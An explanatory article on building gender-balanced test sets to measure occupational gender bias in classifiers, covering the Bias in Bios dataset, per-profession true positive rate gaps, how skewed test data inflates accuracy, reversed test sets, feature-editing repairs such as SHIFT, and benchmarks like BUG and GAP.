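# Gender-Balanced Test Sets for Measuring Occupational Bias

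## Occupational gender bias and how it is tested

A gender-balanced test set contains equal numbers of men and women in each profession. Evaluators build such sets to look for occupational gender bias, which is a difference in how well a machine-learning model works for men and women who do the same job. The usual task is occupation classification, predicting a person's profession from a biography, a photograph or another description. A model that recognises most male surgeons but often misclassifies female surgeons as nurses has an occupational gender bias, even if its average score is high.

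The test compares how often the model is right about women and men within the same profession, such as female and male surgeons, nurses or rappers. The model can pass without calling as many women as men "surgeon". If 15% of the surgeons in the test data are women, a model that made no mistakes would give 15% of its surgeon labels to women, and it would pass.

### Why recruiters and search engines make this matter

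Recruiters often browse candidates' websites to find out what those people currently do, and a classifier could do this for them. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) had this use in mind when they built the *Bias in Bios* dataset, which most later work on the subject uses. The classifier's labels would also determine who appears in a recruiter's search. If it labels a female surgeon as a "physician", she will be missing from a search for surgeons, and neither she nor the recruiter will have any way of noticing.

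The simplest classifier in that study, a logistic regression based only on which words occur in a biography, recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Out of 1,000 such surgeons, the classifier would therefore find about 80 of the 146 women and 606 of the 854 men, so women would make up only 11.6% of the surgeons found. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove from Bayes' theorem that the share of the less numerous gender in a profession falls whenever that gender also has the lower recognition rate. They also simulated a chain of such classifiers, a simplification of real careers in which the people recognised in one round become the candidates in the next, and the smaller group's share kept shrinking.

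In June 2026 a US federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims over hiring tools made by Workday, a personnel software company (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The judge did not find that the tools discriminate. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as "high risk", and New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

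The direction of gender bias varies between models, so it can't be assumed for a new one. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 13 language models pairs of fictitious candidates who differed only in name, and asked whether to call each candidate for a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, recommended calling men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the twelve later models recommended calling women more often, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no gap. Earlier audits had reported gender disparities in résumé ranking and in retrieval-based screening, where a system searches a pool of candidates for those who fit a job. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) lists several of these audits, along with an Indian study that swapped names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

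Gao and colleagues could show that a model treated two equal candidates differently, but not that it was wrong about either of them, because there is no correct answer to whether a candidate should get a callback. In occupation classification, whether a person is a surgeon is a matter of fact, so an evaluator can count the model's mistakes.

### The Bias in Bios dataset

De-Arteaga and colleagues collected their biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines of English text that began with two capitalised words (taken to be a name), followed by "is a" or "is an" and a job title from the US government's standard list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent professions, merging a few variants, so that an "economics professor" counts as a professor. After they removed duplicates by comparing names and professions,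 397,340 biographies remained, with a median length of 72 tokens (words or punctuation marks). The professions differ greatly in size, with 118,400 biographies of professors and 1,406 of rappers.

The label comes from the biography's opening sentence, which is deleted before the model receives the text. In the paper's invented example, Nancy Lee's biography opens by saying that she is a registered nurse, so the correct answer is "nurse". The model's input begins "She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998" and goes on to mention her experience in weight-loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. The model has to choose her occupation from 28 options. It could choose wrongly because a dietitian or a surgeon might also write about weight loss and diabetes, and the word "She" could influence its choice.

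To find out how much such words matter, De-Arteaga and colleagues ran every classifier twice, once on the full text and once on text scrubbed of first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Ms". For Nancy Lee, scrubbing removes only "She" and "Nancy".

The pronouns also supply the gender label. Web biographies are usually in the third person, so "she" marks the subject as a woman and "he" as a man. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this two-way label leaves out people who are neither. It also creates other difficulties for anyone building a new test.

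The original *Bias in Bios* dataset is split into 65% for training (258,370 biographies), 10% for validation (39,635) and 25% for testing (99,335), with each profession's share the same in all three parts. Copies in circulation differ slightly from the original. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2024) used 393,423 biographies in *Balancing the Scales*, while LabHC's public download has 396,189. LabHC attributes the smaller size to the loss of 5,557 biographies, but its version is only 1,151 short of the original. These differences matter little overall, but two results on *Bias in Bios* may not be based on exactly the same people.

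Eshuijs and colleagues published the number of women and men in every profession. A selection:

| Profession | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 3,689 | 289 | 93% |
| Nurse | 17,236 | 1,735 | 91% |
| Physician | 19,579 | 18,986 | 51% |
| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 | 45% |
| Software engineer | 1,089 | 5,817 | 16% |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 15% |
| Rapper | 136 | 1,271 | 10% |

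In half of the 28 professions in Bias in Bios, one gender supplies more than three-quarters of the biographies, and only six professions have between 45% and 55% women. The test set is therefore gender-skewed, which affects the accuracy an evaluator reports on it. The skew also leaves some groups very small. Of the 136 female rappers in the dataset, roughly a quarter, or 34, are in the test data, so a single biography changes the model's score on them by about three percentage points.

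Researchers still use the dataset regularly. In *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, Kher, Do and colleagues (2026) ran 16 small open language models on 30,000 of its test biographies without training the models for the task. Accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 74.6%. Eshuijs and colleagues trained a small neural network on the dataset and reached 81%.

### Cells, true positive rates and precision

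A cell is the set of all test examples of one gender in one profession, such as the male nurses. Bias in Bios has 28 professions and two genders, which makes 56 cells.

The true positive rate is the share of people who hold a profession whom the model correctly assigns to it. Evaluators work it out separately for each cell. Write $Y$ for a person's real profession, $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction and $G$ for gender. For gender $g$ and profession $y$,

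$$\text{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\; Y = y).$$

Everyone in a cell has the same correct answer, so the true positive rate is also just the model's accuracy in that cell.

The gender gap in true positive rate is women's rate minus men's, within one profession:

$$\text{Gap}_{y} = \text{TPR}_{\text{female},y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{male},y}.$$

For the surgeons above, the gap is 54.5 − 71, or −16.5 percentage points. A negative gap means the model misses a larger share of the women than of the men, and a positive gap means the reverse. An unbiased model would have a gap of zero.

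Bias in Bios measures a gap for each of 28 professions, and the gap tends to favour women more in professions with a larger share of women. Across the three kinds of classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues trained, the correlation between the share of women and the gap was 0.82 to 0.86 on the full text. Scrubbing names and pronouns from the text lowered it only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

Those correlations come from comparing different people, and male and female surgeons may write about different work. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, avoided this problem by putting different first names into the same biographies and running more than 12 million prompts through four open language models. In professions with a skewed gender ratio, true positive rates were higher when the name matched the majority gender. Because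 only the name changed, it must have caused the difference.

Comparing a model's accuracy on all women with its accuracy on all men can be misleading, because the two groups hold different jobs and some jobs are easier to recognise than others. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), a paper on reducing bias in language models, reports that on a reduced version of Bias in Bios, the language model Llama-3.1 was right about 69.2% of the men and 76.4% of the women, which looks like a modest advantage for women. But the root mean square of the gaps within professions (square each gap, average the squares, take the root) was 28.5 points. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall figures, but squaring prevents this. Some of the 28.5 points is probably noise from professions with very few men or women in the data, though noise is unlikely to account for most of it.

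Some studies on the same data use "fairness" to mean something else. Kher and colleagues compared the spread of professions that a model predicted for women with the spread it predicted for men, using the total variation distance, which is 0% when the two spreads are identical and 100% when they do not overlap. Because women and men in Bias in Bios hold different jobs, a classifier that made no mistakes would have a distance of about 23%, by the counts in Eshuijs and colleagues. The most accurate of the 16 models had a distance of 23.5%. The model with the smallest distance, 13.3%, classified 28.7% of the biographies correctly. The distance may be a sensible measure for someone who wants a model to predict the same spread of professions for women and men, but it does not show whether the model works equally well for both. The gap in true positive rate does show this, and it remains a standard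 choice. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which studies language models trained on synthetic text, uses it as the main fairness measure.

Precision starts from the model's answers instead of the real professions. It is the share of people assigned to a profession who really hold it:

$$\text{Precision}_{y} = P(Y = y \mid \hat{Y} = y).$$

Suppose a test set contains 100 female surgeons, and the model labels 55 of them "surgeon" but gives the same label to 20 female physicians. Its true positive rate for female surgeons is 55%, and its precision among women for that label is 55 out of 75, or 73%. If a recruiter uses these labels to search for surgeons, a low true positive rate hurts the surgeons who are left out of the results, while low precision mostly wastes the recruiter's time, because the physicians have to be weeded out. Adding another thousand female physicians to the test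 set would not change the true positive rate for female surgeons, but it would probably lower the precision, because the model would have more physicians to mistake for surgeons.

### Three meanings of "balanced"

A "gender-balanced" test set can be balanced in any of three ways. It may have equal totals, with as many women as men in the whole set. It may be balanced within profession, with as many women as men in each one, though there may be far more nurses than surgeons. Or it may have equal cells, with the same number of examples for every combination of profession and gender.

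An invented test set of 200 people and two professions shows how different these are:

| Arrangement | Female nurses | Male nurses | Female surgeons | Male surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals only | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Balanced within profession | 80 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal cells | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

All three rows have 100 women and 100 men, but in the first, each profession is split nine to one by gender, with only 10 male nurses and 10 female surgeons. A model that called every woman a nurse and every man a surgeon would misclassify only those 20 people and get the other 180 right. On either of the other two rows, it would classify exactly half of the people correctly.

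The second and third rows differ in how much weight each profession gets. With 160 nurses and 40 surgeons, overall accuracy mostly reflects how the model does on nurses. Equal cells give every profession the same weight, but the mix of professions no longer resembles the original data. A test set with equal cells is always balanced within each profession, and a set balanced within each profession always has equal totals, but neither converse is always true.

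Bias in Bios comes close to the first row. Women make up 46% of its subjects overall, but 91% of its nurses and 10% of its rappers. A summary that gave only the overall figure would hide these differences. The number of examples in each cell shows which kind of balance a test set has.

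## What a gender-skewed test set does to reported accuracy

A single accuracy figure for nurses averages the model's accuracy on female and male nurses, weighted by how many of each are in the test set. In Bias in Bios, 91% of the nurses are women, so the figure depends almost entirely on the model's accuracy on women and would barely change if the model did badly on men.

### Accuracy within a profession is a weighted average

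Let $\pi_y$ be the share of women among the test examples of profession $y$. The share of all those examples that the model gets right is

$$\text{Acc}_y = \pi_y\,\text{TPR}_{\text{female},y} + (1-\pi_y)\,\text{TPR}_{\text{male},y}.$$

Each gender's true positive rate counts in proportion to that gender's share of the profession. For the surgeons in the study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, this puts the accuracy of the simplest classifier, known as a bag-of-words classifier, at

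$$0.146 \times 54.5\% + 0.854 \times 71\% = 68.6\%.$$

On a test set with as many female surgeons as male, the classifier would recognise 62.8% of them, halfway between its rates for women and men. The same classifier scores 68.6% on the skewed test set because most of the surgeons in it are men, whom it recognises more often. That score is close to the men's rate, and a female surgeon who relied on it would overestimate her own chance of being recognised by 14 points.

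The difference between the skewed and the balanced figure depends on both the skew and the gap:

$$\text{Acc}_y^{\text{skewed}} - \text{Acc}_y^{\text{balanced}} = \left(\pi_y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\text{Gap}_y.$$

For the surgeons, the skewed figure is higher than the balanced one by (0.146 − 0.5) × (−16.5), or 5.8 points. Among professors, 45% of whom are women, the same gap would raise the figure by only 0.8 points. If a model has no gap, its score is the same whatever the mix of women and men. The skewed figure is higher when the more numerous gender has the higher true positive rate, which is the pattern De-Arteaga and colleagues found.

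A model can score high on a gender-skewed profession even if it does very badly on the smaller group. In the counts Eshuijs and colleagues published, 136 of 1,407 rappers are women, so a model that recognised every male rapper and no female rapper would score 90.3% on rappers. Of the 3,978 dietitians, 289 are men, so a model could miss every man and still score 92.7%.

Accuracy over all 28 professions is even less informative. Female surgeons make up 0.5% of the biographies in those counts. If the bag-of-words classifier misclassified every female surgeon, its overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.3 points, which few evaluators would notice. If all 56 combinations of profession and gender had equal numbers of biographies, each would have 1.8% of the weight, and the same failure would lower accuracy by only about one point. Equal numbers correct the weighting within a profession, but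 an evaluator still has to check each combination to find out where a model fails.

The same is true within one profession. A balanced accuracy of 62.8% could come from rates of 54.5% and 71%, or from 62.8% for both women and men, so it doesn't show the gap between them. A reader who has the accuracy on both the original and the rebalanced test set can calculate the gap by solving the formula above, where (68.6 − 62.75) ÷ (0.146 − 0.5) gives −16.5 points. This is sometimes useful when a published result lists both accuracies but leaves out the separate rates.

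The weighting can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose a second classifier recognises 65% of the female surgeons and 65% of the male ones. On the skewed test data, it scores 65% and the bag-of-words classifier scores 68.6%. With equal numbers of women and men, it still scores 65%, but the bag-of-words classifier drops to 62.8%. Someone who chose by accuracy on the skewed data would therefore pick the bag-of-words classifier, despite its 16.5-point gap between male and female surgeons.

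### From accuracy to the share of women among those found

The weighted average also helps to explain why women's share of the surgeons shrank in the results of De-Arteaga and colleagues. By Bayes' theorem, the share of women among the correctly recognised members of a profession is

$$P(\text{female} \mid Y = \hat{Y} = y) = \frac{\pi_y\,\text{TPR}_{\text{female},y}}{\text{Acc}_y},$$

which for surgeons is 0.146 × 0.545 ÷ 0.686, or 11.6%.

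The proof that this share must fall takes one more line. Divide the expression for women by the same expression for men, and the denominators cancel:

$$\frac{P(\text{female} \mid Y=\hat{Y}=y)}{P(\text{male} \mid Y=\hat{Y}=y)} = \frac{\pi_y}{1-\pi_y}\cdot\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{female},y}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{male},y}}.$$

The first factor on the right is the ratio of women to men before classification. The second is below 1 whenever the model recognises women less often than men, so the ratio falls after classification. For surgeons the second factor is 54.5 ÷ 71, or 0.77. The inequality holds for any starting share, but De-Arteaga and colleagues state it for the less numerous gender because only then does the fall worsen an existing imbalance.

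In their ten-round simulation, the factor changed from round to round. They fitted a straight line relating a gender's share of a profession to its gap, so a shrinking share led to a wider gap in the next round.

A balanced test set is enough to measure the factor of 0.77, which depends only on the two true positive rates, but it gives the wrong share of women among the surgeons found. With equal numbers of women and men in the test set, that share would be 43.4%, which does not describe any real pool of candidates. To estimate who would appear in a recruiter's search, an evaluator has to combine the true positive rates with the real proportions of women and men among surgeons.

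### Why using gender raises accuracy on skewed data

Besides affecting how an evaluator averages the results, the skew makes gender useful evidence about a person's job, so a classifier that uses gender will score higher on test data with the same skew.

Suppose a biography could describe either a surgeon or a physician, and its wording is $r$ times as common among surgeons as among physicians, with $r$ the same for women and men. The odds that the person is a surgeon are then $r$ times the ratio of surgeons to physicians of that gender. In the counts from Eshuijs and colleagues, this ratio is 0.10 for women (1,972 surgeons to 19,579 physicians) and 0.60 for men (11,301 to 18,986). The most accurate rule is to answer "surgeon" whenever the odds exceed 1, which means when $r$ is above 9.9 for a woman and above 1.7 for a man. If $r$ is 5, the rule labels a man "surgeon" and a woman "physician",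 even though the wording is equally strong evidence for both.

On data with these proportions, no rule that ignores gender can be more accurate than this rule. It mostly misclassifies female surgeons, because it requires far stronger evidence to recognise them, and male physicians, because it too readily calls them surgeons. In a test set balanced by gender within each profession, the ratio of surgeons to physicians is the same for women and men, so the two thresholds are equal and using gender does not improve accuracy.

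De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that their neural network may have been doing this. It gave weight to the word "women" even in professions where it had little or no gap, and they name physicians and surgeons as a pair that gender could help to separate. Their evidence is indirect because it rests on which words the network weighted most heavily. But most evaluators draw training and test data from the same pool, and the arithmetic shows why they can't expect accuracy to reveal this behavior.

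### A classifier that reads only gender

Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut: it predicts the label in the training data, but it is not what the model is meant to use. In the extreme case the shortcut is all the classifier uses. Take two professions, professor and nurse, and a classifier that calls every man a professor and every woman a nurse. Its accuracy equals the share of test examples whose gender matches the stereotype:

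| Classifier | All examples match the stereotype | Equal cells | No example matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only gender | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always identifies the real job | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If all the professors in a test set are men and all the nurses are women, a classifier that uses only gender scores 100%, the same as one that identifies occupations correctly regardless of gender. When the test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, the gender-only classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the other's stays at 100%. Overall accuracy still doesn't distinguish the gender-only classifier from random guessing, which also averages 50%.

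The individual cells do. The coin toss is right about half the people in each of the four cells, whereas the gender-reader is right about all the male professors and female nurses and about none of the female professors and male nurses. Researchers often summarise this by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the cell where the model does worst:

$$\text{Worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g,\,y}\ \text{TPR}_{g,y}.$$

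Worst-group accuracy is 50% for the coin toss and 0% for the gender-reader. Because it is the lowest accuracy in any cell, the number of examples in each cell affects it only through chance, which matters a good deal when cells are small. If a model's real accuracy on female rappers is 70%, a test on 34 of them has a standard error of about 8 points. With 56 cells, the lowest figure will often come from a small cell that scored low by chance. Worst-group accuracy is most trustworthy when there are few cells and all of them are large.

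### Professors and nurses

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, created almost this extreme case. They trained a classifier only on real biographies of male professors and female nurses from Bias in Bios, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

The classifier was a simple one. Each biography went through Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and Marks and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over the words of the text. A linear classifier learned to separate professors from nurses using those averages, while the language model itself stayed unchanged. For comparison they trained a second classifier in the same way on balanced data. They also tried a repair called SHIFT on the first one. On equal cells the results were:

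| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on male professors and female nurses | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| The same, after SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, after SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Agreement with gender is how often the classifier predicted "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. It would be 100% for a classifier that used only gender and 50% for one that always identified the real profession. The skew-trained classifier scored 87.4%, much closer to the gender-only result. The classifier trained on balanced data used the same language model and identified the profession correctly 93.0% of the time, so the biographies contained enough information to tell professors from nurses. The skew-trained classifier didn't need that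 information to do well on its training data, where gender usually predicted profession.

An evaluator with a test set as skewed as the training data would have missed all this. The results table doesn't report accuracy on such a test, but two of the published numbers imply it. Let $M$ be the accuracy on people who match the stereotype (male professors and female nurses) and $N$ the accuracy on those who don't. With equal cells, accuracy on profession is $(M+N)/2$. The classifier's answer agrees with gender when it is right about someone who matches or wrong about someone who doesn't, so agreement with gender is $(M+1-N)/2$. The published values are 61.9% for accuracy on profession and 87.4% for agreement with gender, which give $M$ = 99.3% and $N$ = 24.5%.

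So the same classifier would score about 99% on male professors and female nurses, and about 25% on female professors and male nurses. The published worst-group accuracy of 24.4% fits this and implies that the classifier did about equally badly on the latter two groups. These estimates are approximate because they assume that all four groups are exactly the same size and that every figure comes from the same set of predictions. One comparison method in the same table has three figures that can't all be right under those assumptions.

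Marks and colleagues correctly describe their training set as a worst case. In the full dataset, 45% of the professors are women, and a classifier trained on that data could not have relied so heavily on gender. The experiment shows how far accuracy on skewed data can differ from accuracy on equal cells, but it doesn't measure the difference for a classifier trained on ordinary biographies.

#### What the repair changed

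SHIFT uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a language model's activations into separate features, many of which a person can interpret. Marks and colleagues found 67 features that drove the classifier's answers. They inspected each by hand, judged 55 irrelevant to the task (one responded to female-related words in biographies of women), and set those to zero. This raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5%. They then retrained the linear classifier, still only on male professors and female nurses, and it matched the classifier trained on balanced data.

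SHIFT's repair may be narrower than these numbers suggest. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, reports that the method works through features tied to individual tokens. Marks and colleagues also observed that many of the features detected gendered pronouns or names. Removing those features is much like scrubbing those words from the text, so SHIFT's success here is weak evidence that it would remove subtler signs of gender.

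*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes the professor–nurse test as a task called spurious correlation removal. The evaluator trains a classifier on biased data, removes features related to gender, and measures how accurately the edited classifier predicts profession on a balanced set. The score compares this accuracy with that of the original biased classifier and that of a classifier trained directly on the profession label.

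That score uses average accuracy, which can hide a large change in the worst group. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, retrained the sparse autoencoders on text resembling the biographies and applied SHIFT again. Average accuracy rose by 1.7 points, from 88.5% to 90.2%, while worst-group accuracy rose by 12.5 points, from 76.0% to 88.5%. Some of the gain may come from a difference in how the features were chosen. Marks and colleagues used human judgement and no balanced labels, whereas Muhamed and colleagues chose the features that contributed most to predicting gender on the balanced set. When the classifier was also retrained after SHIFT, the worst-group improvement shrank to half a point.

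The two measures diverge most clearly in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper repeats the professor–nurse test on two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and compares SHIFT with a new method, CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso finds the influential features by sparse linear regression, which keeps only a few predictors. This avoids SHIFT's compute-intensive step of estimating the effect of intervening on each feature, but a person still has to decide which features concern gender.

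| Classifier | Gemma-2-2B, average | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, average | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the skewed set | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso and retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
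| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

The skew-trained classifier on Gemma-2-2B has a higher average accuracy than the one on Pythia-70M, 69.6% against 61.9%, but a lower accuracy in its worst cell, 4.1% against 24.4%. For the Gemma classifier to average 69.6%, its other three cells must average 91.4%, with none below 74%, so its errors were concentrated in one cell. It was not relying on gender alone, because that would have made it fail equally in two cells. An evaluator who saw only the average would not know that the classifier was wrong about almost everyone in one group.

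SHIFT then raised Gemma-2-2B's average accuracy by 3 points and its worst-group accuracy by 40. An evaluator who saw only the average might have concluded that SHIFT had almost no effect.

After retraining, CircuitLasso and SHIFT score within about a point of each other, too close to rank on this evidence. Yin and colleagues base their argument for CircuitLasso on speed. Before retraining, CircuitLasso took 47 seconds on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 371 for SHIFT. On Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds, compared with 908. These times exclude the hours a person spends interpreting features.

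### Reversed test sets

A reversed test set flips the usual association between gender and profession. If most nurses in the training data are women and most attorneys are men, the test set contains only male nurses and female attorneys. The gender-reading classifier scores 0% on such a set (last column of its table).

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers this way on ten pairs of professions from Bias in Bios, each combining a majority-male profession with a majority-female one. They resampled the training data into two groups, one in which 99% of people had the majority gender of their profession and one in which 80% did. Everyone in the test data had the minority gender of their profession.

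The experiment compared two ways of training the same linear classifier on top of DistilBERT, another small language model, which was left unchanged. Standard training pools the two groups and minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation keeps the groups separate and adds a penalty whenever rescaling the classifier's outputs would improve its fit in one of them. A classifier that relies on a cue that is 99% reliable in one group and 80% reliable in the other can't fit both, so the penalty pushes it away from that cue. This method requires data divided into groups where the shortcut varies in strength, but nobody has to identify gender as the shortcut.

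Averaged over the ten pairs, standard training scored 43.35% on the reversed test and invariant training 78.78%. Half of the pairs below come from the five that Grunenwald and colleagues selected as similar professions and half from the five they selected as dissimilar ones, judged by how close the average biographies were in DistilBERT's representation:

| Pair | Similarity | Standard training | Invariant training |
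|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney and paralegal | Similar | 8.4% | 47.1% |
| Professor and psychologist | Similar | 22.5% | 79.6% |
| Physician and nurse | Similar | 35.0% | 83.6% |
| Rapper and psychologist | Dissimilar | 39.8% | 79.4% |
| Rapper and nurse | Dissimilar | 52.7% | 87.0% |
| Rapper and paralegal | Dissimilar | 77.3% | 86.9% |

Standard training averaged 28.3% on the five similar pairs and 58.4% on the five dissimilar ones. Invariant training averaged 72.3% and 85.3%. Grunenwald and colleagues' explanation is that attorneys and paralegals write about much the same work, so gender is comparatively easy to use, whereas a rapper's biography makes the job obvious. Similarity doesn't explain every result, because standard training did worse on rappers and psychologists, a dissimilar pair, than on chiropractors and nurses (41.9%), a similar one.

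Grunenwald and colleagues obtained these scores after deliberately giving 25% of the training biographies the wrong profession label, while leaving the test labels correct. They added the wrong labels because a profession's vocabulary predicts it so well that classifiers would otherwise have relied little on gender. The 43.35% therefore measures how standard training behaves when gender predicts the training labels almost perfectly and vocabulary is weak evidence. It should not be read as an estimate for classifiers trained on correctly labeled biographies.

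In a supplementary run with six professions, accuracy dropped less. The model with standard training scored 89.7% on validation data and 70.6% on reversed data, where guessing would give 17%, and about a quarter of its answers followed the reversed gender cue. This was a single run, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

#### What reversal adds to balance

A classifier that could not tell two professions apart would get about half the answers right, whatever the mix of women and men. The only natural explanation for a score below chance on a reversed set is that the classifier follows a cue that points to the wrong profession. Standard training scored below 50% on seven of the ten pairs, including 8.4% on attorneys and paralegals.

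A balanced average can't show how much a classifier relies on gender. Even if the attorney–paralegal classifier had been right about every male attorney and every female paralegal, its accuracy on equal cells would have been only 54.2%. An evaluator who saw that score would reasonably conclude that the classifier had learned next to nothing. The reversed score shows that it had learned to sort people by gender, and did so about nine times out of ten.

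A skewed test set can also reverse which training method scores higher. Besides the biographies, Grunenwald and colleagues ran nine experiments on book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, creating the shortcut themselves by inserting words or selecting examples. In all nine, standard training scored higher on validation data with the training-time skew, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but lower on reversed data, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Anyone who selected a method by its score on skewed data would have made the wrong choice every time, at least for a model later used on people who break the pattern.

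A score above 50% on a reversed set is harder to interpret. The classifier might score 52.7% on rappers and nurses because it relies on gender half the time or because the task is difficult. Only a comparison with male rappers and female nurses could distinguish these explanations, and a reversed set includes neither group. A reversed set also can't detect overcorrection. A classifier that called every man a nurse and every woman an attorney would score 100% on a set of male nurses and female attorneys.

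Reversal also requires deciding which gender is the usual one, and in some professions neither clearly is. Grunenwald and colleagues treat physicians as a male profession when they pair them with nurses, but 51% of physicians are women in the counts from Eshuijs and colleagues. Professors also count as male, so the "reversed" professors are the women, who make up 45% of the profession.

The dataset also contains only 268 male paralegals, and the attorney–paralegal experiment needs some of them for training as well as for the reversed test.

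A test set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation already contains a reversed test set. In the professor–nurse experiment, the reversed set is the female professors and male nurses, on whom the skew-trained classifier scored about 25%. Reporting their results separately from those for the male professors and female nurses shows both the below-chance accuracy and the comparison needed to interpret it. A dedicated reversed set is worth building mainly when test examples are limited, because it uses all of them on people whom the shortcut gets wrong.

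## Existing benchmarks with equal numbers of men and women

Bias in Bios, the usual dataset for occupation classification, is not gender-balanced. Most ready-made benchmarks with equal numbers of men and women test a different task, such as working out whom a pronoun refers to, translating a sentence with the right gender or scoring a job application. None of the benchmarks below involves predicting someone's profession, so they suit evaluators whose systems do one of those other tasks. Anyone evaluating an occupation classifier will probably have to build a test set, but can still learn from the designs and mistakes of these benchmarks.

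Many of them also have equal numbers only in total or within broad groups of professions, not in each profession.

### Sentences taken from real text

In *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021) introduced BUG, a dataset of 108,419 English sentences for testing coreference and translation models. They searched Wikipedia, biomedical abstracts and Covid-19 papers for 14 grammatical patterns that usually link a pronoun to a profession, and kept sentences that mention one of 183 professions. A sentence counts as stereotypical if the pronoun matches the gender of most people in that profession, according to US figures, and as anti-stereotypical if it doesn't. A coreference model, which works out which words in a text refer to the same person, has to link the pronoun to the profession, while a translation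 model has to give the profession the right grammatical gender.

The full dataset has 82,270 sentences about men and 26,149 about women. Its balanced part has 25,844 sentences, with equal numbers about men and women and equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

Those totals imply that the mostly male professions, taken together, have as many women as men, and so do the mostly female ones. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of men in mostly male and mostly female professions, and let $c$ and $d$ be the numbers of women in mostly female and mostly male ones. There are $a+c$ stereotypical sentences and $a+b$ men. These numbers are equal, so $b=c$. The number of anti-stereotypical sentences, $b+d$, also equals the number of men, so $a=d$. But the numbers of men and women can still differ within a single profession. The men could be mostly captains and the women mostly officers,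 so an evaluator who wants to compare male and female captains has to count them first.

The pattern search also makes mistakes. Seventeen people checked a sample and judged 85% of the labels correct. In one mislabeled sentence, "A physician who respects her autonomy should respect Ann's right to make this decision," the pattern links "her" to the physician. A model that correctly links "her" to Ann would lose a point and appear to have failed on a female physician. Levy and colleagues published the checked sentences separately as Gold BUG, which has 1,337 sentences about men and 383 about women. A user who wants checked labels and equal numbers would be left with 766 sentences.

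Skew also raised reported accuracy on the full dataset. Three translation models averaged 69.9% on it over eight languages, compared with 47.6% in earlier work on balanced, artificial sentences. Levy and colleagues attribute the difference to BUG's surplus of men and of stereotypical sentences, but these can explain only about half of it. Accuracy averaged about 34 points higher for men than for women, so going from 50% men to 76% would raise it by roughly 0.26 × 34, or 9 points, and the surplus of stereotypical sentences would add two or three more. The rest of the difference probably comes from newer models or easier sentences.

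GAP is another coreference benchmark from real text, but it has no professions. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) presents 4,454 passages from Wikipedia, each with two names and a pronoun that could refer to either. Half of the pronouns are masculine and half feminine. In one passage, "McFerran's horse farm was named Glen View", and after "his death in 1885" John E. Green acquired it. The model has to link "his" to McFerran, not Green.

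The initial search had found nine masculine pronouns for every feminine one, so Webster and colleagues kept a much larger share of the feminine ones. They noticed that many of these referred to characters in films and television, so the men and women in the set were equal in number but not equally varied. GAP can show whether a model handles "she" and "he" equally well, but a difference between the two scores is weak evidence of occupational bias.

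*GeBioToolkit* (Costa-jussà, Li Lin and España-Bonet, 2019) presents GeBioCorpus, a translation test set in English, Spanish and Catalan built from Wikipedia biographies. It has 2,000 sentences, 1,000 about women and 1,000 about men, which native or fluent speakers corrected by hand. The sentences about women come from 257 biographies and those about men from 339. Each biography belongs to one of nine broad fields, such as healthcare or politics, and men and women are not equally represented within them. The imbalance is largest in religion, sports, and a field that combines law enforcement, social movements and the armed forces.

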